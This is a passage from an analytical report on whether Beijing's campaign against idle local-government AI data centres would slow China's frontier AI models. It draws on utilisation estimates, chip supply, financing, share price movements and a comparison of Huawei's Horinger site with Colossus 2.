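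For computing, the sceptics have the better case so far. Beijing has asked local officials to avoid duplication, but it also sets adoption targets, arranges loans and praises fast-growing hubs. Officials risk missing a target if they build too little AI, and can usually defend building too much as following national policy. I expect local governments to choose projects better before they start fewer of them, unless Beijing begins to punish officials for idle centres.

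AI has the same basic problem as cars and solar panels, which is that local governments finance the early growth, copy one another and then protect the weaker firms. But while car sales are falling and solar companies can make far more than China needs, Guo expects China to be short of computing for the next five years. Growing demand could fill some data centres that are now idle, provided they have the right chips and are close enough to their users.

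Computing equipment also ages faster than most factories, and unused computing time can't be stored and sold the next year, as polysilicon can. Slow consolidation is therefore a worse remedy for AI, because a chip may be scrap before its owner finds a buyer or goes bankrupt. But old overcapacity also disappears without anyone closing it, since a city that stops replacing its chips will have little useful computing left in about five years.

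AI also ranks higher than electric cars among the Party's priorities. In its October 2025 recommendations for the new five-year plan, the Party left electric cars off its list of strategic emerging industries and called for AI to be used throughout the economy. Local officials can take the omission as permission to stop supporting carmakers, but they have had no such signal about AI.

Chip shortages could give Beijing more control over computing than it has over solar panels. 赛格大道 reports that SMIC can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, while demand for Chinese AI chips exceeds 4.2 million. Beijing could press suppliers to serve approved centres first. But Guo finds that centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips are mostly full while those with lesser brands are mostly idle, so a county that can't get Nvidia or Huawei chips may still buy lesser brands.

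## Whether cutting local waste would slow the most advanced models

Building fewer local government computing centres would probably not delay China's frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time). The companies that train these models make little use of the centres. These companies are short of advanced chips, which most of the idle centres never had.

### Too many low-end chips, too few advanced ones

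China has idle low-end chips and a shortage of advanced ones, as *Study Times* complained in November 2026. That month the Economic Daily commentary *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026) reported that one leading AI company had stopped taking new subscribers because its computing capacity was almost fully used. Yet customers were using little more than a third of the country's AI computing capacity.

A company in that position cannot simply rent the idle chips. To train a large model, engineers divide the work among thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results. If the links are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. According to 心智观察所, 1,000 poorly connected chips may do less useful work than 200 well-tuned ones. Ten local centres with 1,000 chips each are therefore no substitute for one centre with 10,000, especially if the local centres are in different cities.

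Software is the other obstacle, because most developers write for Nvidia's chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the research group Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, blames idle equipment on compatibility problems, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and customers.

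Guo cites a market estimate that China needs about 2.58 million petaflops of high-end AI computing in 2026, almost a fifth more than all the AI computing it had in June. The shortage of high-end computing must be larger than that gap, because the June total includes mid-range and low-end chips.

The claim that leading companies run at full load needs some caution because it comes largely from the companies themselves. Guo's low figures for server use in the largest centres don't necessarily contradict it, because those centres have many different owners, and the centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips are mostly full.

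### Who trains frontier models, and with whose money

China's most advanced models come from large internet companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance and specialised laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). These developers use their own clusters or rent from cloud companies. They still rely largely on Nvidia hardware abroad for the most advanced training, as Graylin heard in Shanghai.

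Much of that foreign capacity is in South-East Asia. 赛格大道 reports that investors have put $49 billion into data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, about a third of it with Chinese backing. ByteDance alone has invested more than $2.1 billion there. If a Chinese county cancels a data centre, ByteDance still has the same computing power to train a model in Johor.

Training on Chinese chips is possible but harder. DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips delayed one of its models, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50,000 Chinese chips. Even if the claim is true, Meituan needed 50 times as many chips as a typical local centre has.

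The large companies pay for computing from their own revenue, bank loans and share sales. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026), which summarises Rhodium's research, notes that American companies borrow more through bonds. The laboratories depend more on outside investors, including some public ones. Graylin reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that its valuation rests partly on an expectation of state support.

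*Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) reports that provinces also finance competing AI companies, sometimes including ones based in other provinces. Local governments therefore probably matter more to frontier AI as investors in laboratories than as owners of computing centres.

### An illustration with 100 units of computing

Suppose China has 100 units of AI computing capacity. Local governments' companies own 35 units, and customers use 30% of them, or 10.5. Everyone else owns 65 units and uses 70% of them, or 45.5, so the country uses 56 units in total.

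If Beijing closed half of the local capacity, the country would lose 17.5 units of capacity but only 5.25 units of actual use, about 9% of total use, assuming the closed centres were as busy as those that stayed open. Closing the idlest centres first would reduce the loss. Customers could also move to the remaining local centres, which could handle all 10.5 units of local work by running at 60% of capacity.

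The 35 units are based on the local share of investors that Sheng cites, not a share of capacity. Guo's market shares for telecoms operators, cloud companies and other computing providers leave about 25% for local state companies. The 70% rate for everyone else is purely an assumption, and probably a generous one, because it gives a national rate of 56%, whereas the published estimates are between 30% and 37%. With everyone else at 40%, the national rate would be 36.5%.

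| Assumptions | Units in use before | Units of use lost | Share of use lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local 35 units at 30%, others 65 at 70% | 56 | 5.25 | 9% |
| Local 25 units at 30%, others 75 at 70% | 60 | 3.75 | 6% |
| Local 35 units at 30%, others 65 at 40% | 36.5 | 5.25 | 14% |

Even the 14% overstates the effect on frontier models, because it includes every kind of work. Guo estimates that training accounts for only a quarter of AI computing, and most local centres are too small to train a large model. If a tenth of the lost use could have gone to frontier training, frontier training would lose about half a unit, or roughly 1% of all use.

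The illustration covers only existing centres. If Beijing stopped new ones, the loss would grow each year, but it would still be mainly chips that frontier developers do not want.

### How less local building could help the leaders

The largest gain could come from making better use of idle local chips, without closing any centres. Companies that train models also have to run them for customers, and older chips can do some of that work. For example, a company with 100 advanced chips might use 60 to serve customers and 40 to train its next model. Moving a quarter of the customer work to rented local chips would free 15 advanced chips, raising the number available for training from 40 to 55, an increase of more than a third.

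Beijing's plan to link data centres is meant to make this kind of sharing easier, so a successful campaign against waste could speed up frontier training. Sharing would be difficult in practice because distant centres are slow to reach and, Economic Daily notes, different owners have no trusted way to measure and pay for shared work. If Beijing closed the centres instead of linking them, it would give up this possible gain.

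Cancelled local orders could also free factory capacity. Chinese factories can make only a limited number of advanced chips, and they serve the biggest customers first, according to 财经杂志's *最高跌超85%，国产GPU为何集体下跌？* (2026). If a county stopped buying lesser-known chips, a factory might make more chips for Huawei. But factories already give Huawei high priority, so the gain would probably be small.

More credit for AI laboratories is a less certain benefit. The computing projects planned in early 2025 were to cost almost half of what Rhodium expects large companies to spend on AI in 2026. Banks that avoided bad local projects would have more to lend. But a bank may lend to a local state company because it expects the government to prevent a default, and it has less reason to trust a laboratory that loses money.

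Engineers may be scarcer than money. Economic Daily describes a centre that stayed mostly idle until the manufacturer's engineers came to work there and raised its use above 80%. Engineers with those skills could otherwise help a laboratory adapt its model to Chinese chips, work that Graylin says already takes up a lot of developers' time.

Electricity freed by cutting local waste would help the most advanced models least. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) finds that electricity is a main limit on data centres outside China, while Chinese developers complain mainly about a shortage of computing power. Idle centres also use relatively little electricity, so closing them would not free much.

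### How it could slow them

Start-ups could suffer if local governments went further than Beijing has asked and cut their subsidies too. Hohhot, for example, budgets 20 million yuan a year for vouchers that help companies pay for AI models, on top of its computing vouchers, according to 廉. Graylin reports that local governments also offer start-ups offices, some computing and access to city and provincial leaders, which many people consider the most valuable of these benefits. Established companies could manage without this help, but a future competitor to DeepSeek might not.

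Chinese chipmakers could lose customers too. Beijing's rule that state-funded data centres must buy Chinese chips gave these companies a protected market, and fewer local centres would shrink it. Smaller makers are the most exposed. Biren, which designs AI chips, increased its revenue roughly twentyfold in the first half of 2026, to 1.24 billion yuan, but still lost 377 million, 财经杂志 reports. If such companies ran out of money, frontier developers might have fewer Chinese chips to choose from in a few years. Those developers would notice little in the next year, because many don't train on Chinese chips.

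Lin argues that fierce competition has driven China's AI progress as much as state direction has. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and its main rivals followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75%. If Beijing treated such price cuts as involution and stopped them, companies would have less reason to make their models cheaper to run.

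However, competition between laboratories does not depend on counties building data centres. The price cuts also leave companies with less money for training. The field is already shrinking without a ban. Graylin saw far fewer models at the Shanghai conference in 2026 than the more than 100 on show a year earlier. A campaign against price cuts would probably affect frontier development more than one against local data centres, but it could either speed up that development or slow it down.

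### The fall in chip shares on 25 November 2026

On the day the *Study Times* article appeared, Biren's shares fell 24.7% in Hong Kong. Iluvatar CoreX, another designer of AI chips, fell 18.5%, and the chip manufacturer Hua Hong fell 17.3%. Losses in mainland China were smaller, at 11.2% for MetaX and 6.4% for Cambricon. Several other explanations fit these falls better than the idea that investors expected Beijing to cut AI spending.

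Chip shares fell across Asia that day after losses on Wall Street. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, lost 8.1% and Samsung lost 9.1%, according to 中财网's *AI投资回报疑虑加剧 亚洲芯片股集体暴跌* (2026). In Japan, Advantest fell 13%. It supplies Nvidia with chip-testing equipment, and its sales depend little on Chinese counties. An analyst quoted by 金融界 said investors doubted that AI spending would last beyond 2027.

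Chinese chipmakers had problems of their own. On 16 November the United States issued a rule that requires approval before foreign factories make certain advanced chips for Chinese customers. TSMC and Samsung then reportedly paused some deliveries. Investors who spoke to 财经杂志 also mentioned high valuations, talk of too much computing capacity worldwide and Biren's repeated share sales. Biren denied a rumour that it would have to redesign its next chip.

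It was also the first trading day after the announcement of an investigation into Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a supporter of the city's technology industry. The announcement named no companies, but the fund manager KraneShares thought the uncertainty explained part of the losses, Radar Digital reports.

The decline had also begun before the article. Hua Hong's shares fell more than 10% on 20 November and Biren's fell too, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股芯片股午后下挫 长光辰芯跌超12%* (2026). A month earlier, Ge (2026) reported in *Chart of the Day* that shares in Cambricon and Hygon were sliding even though both companies' sales and profits had grown strongly.

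The pattern of losses cannot isolate the article's effect. Shares in the smaller chipmakers fell most, as expected if investors feared that local governments would stop buying. But the American rule also threatened the smaller chipmakers more, because Chinese factories give priority to larger ones.

Share prices recovered just as fast. On 27 November an index of Shanghai's technology board rose 14.2%, and the State Council called for more support for the stock market, according to Xinhua's *China's major stock indexes surge, chip shares rally* (2026). By 1 December investors were buying shares in Chinese chip suppliers because they expected American restrictions to increase demand for Chinese chips, as Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) reports. Within a week, the same restrictions had been used to explain both a fall and a rally, so the share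 prices are very weak evidence about Beijing's intentions.

### Chip scarcity is a separate limit

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how chips can limit even a favoured project. It is one of China's largest AI data centres and belongs to an approved hub with cheap power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that the site can do as much computing as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The site uses 170 megawatts and cost about $6.4 billion.

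Epoch AI put Horinger's capacity at only about 7% of that of Colossus 2, the data centre that SpaceX runs in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Horinger reached its present size in August 2026. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre had about 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024, so the Chinese site was two years behind.

The gap is likely to widen. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, while the world record has been doubling every seven months. These figures are estimates based on satellite images, company statements and reported rack occupancy, but even if Horinger were twice as large as Epoch AI thinks, it would have only about a seventh of Colossus 2's capacity. The estimates also cover only one Chinese site, and Chinese companies can use several sites or rent computing abroad.

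Horinger's problem is the number and quality of chips Huawei can make. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much of it and gets almost three times as much computing from each gigabyte, according to Epoch AI. By 2028 the group expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much memory and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Multiplied together, these figures put Huawei at about 1% of Nvidia's total computing output that year. Nvidia sells to the whole world, so the figures don't compare China with the United States, but they show how little Huawei could gain from a few cancelled county orders.

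American policy has made the shortage worse. China Money Network's *China AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Upheaval Revives US Chip Fears* (2026) reported on 13 November that investors feared new limits on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips abroad. Washington issued its rule on remote access three days later. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026) reports that the restrictions now cover some foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies. Leading developers have since said they will move faster to Huawei and Alibaba chips, Yicai Global reports, though training advanced models on those chips remains difficult.

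People concerned about frontier development, including those who fear losing control of advanced AI, can therefore expect Beijing's campaign against local waste to slow it very little. The campaign could prevent many bad data centres without delaying the next frontier model. It might even bring that model forward if companies moved customer work to idle chips. Slowing the leading AI companies would require restricting their chips, loans or training runs. American export controls and Beijing's limits on imported chips already limit their chip supply.
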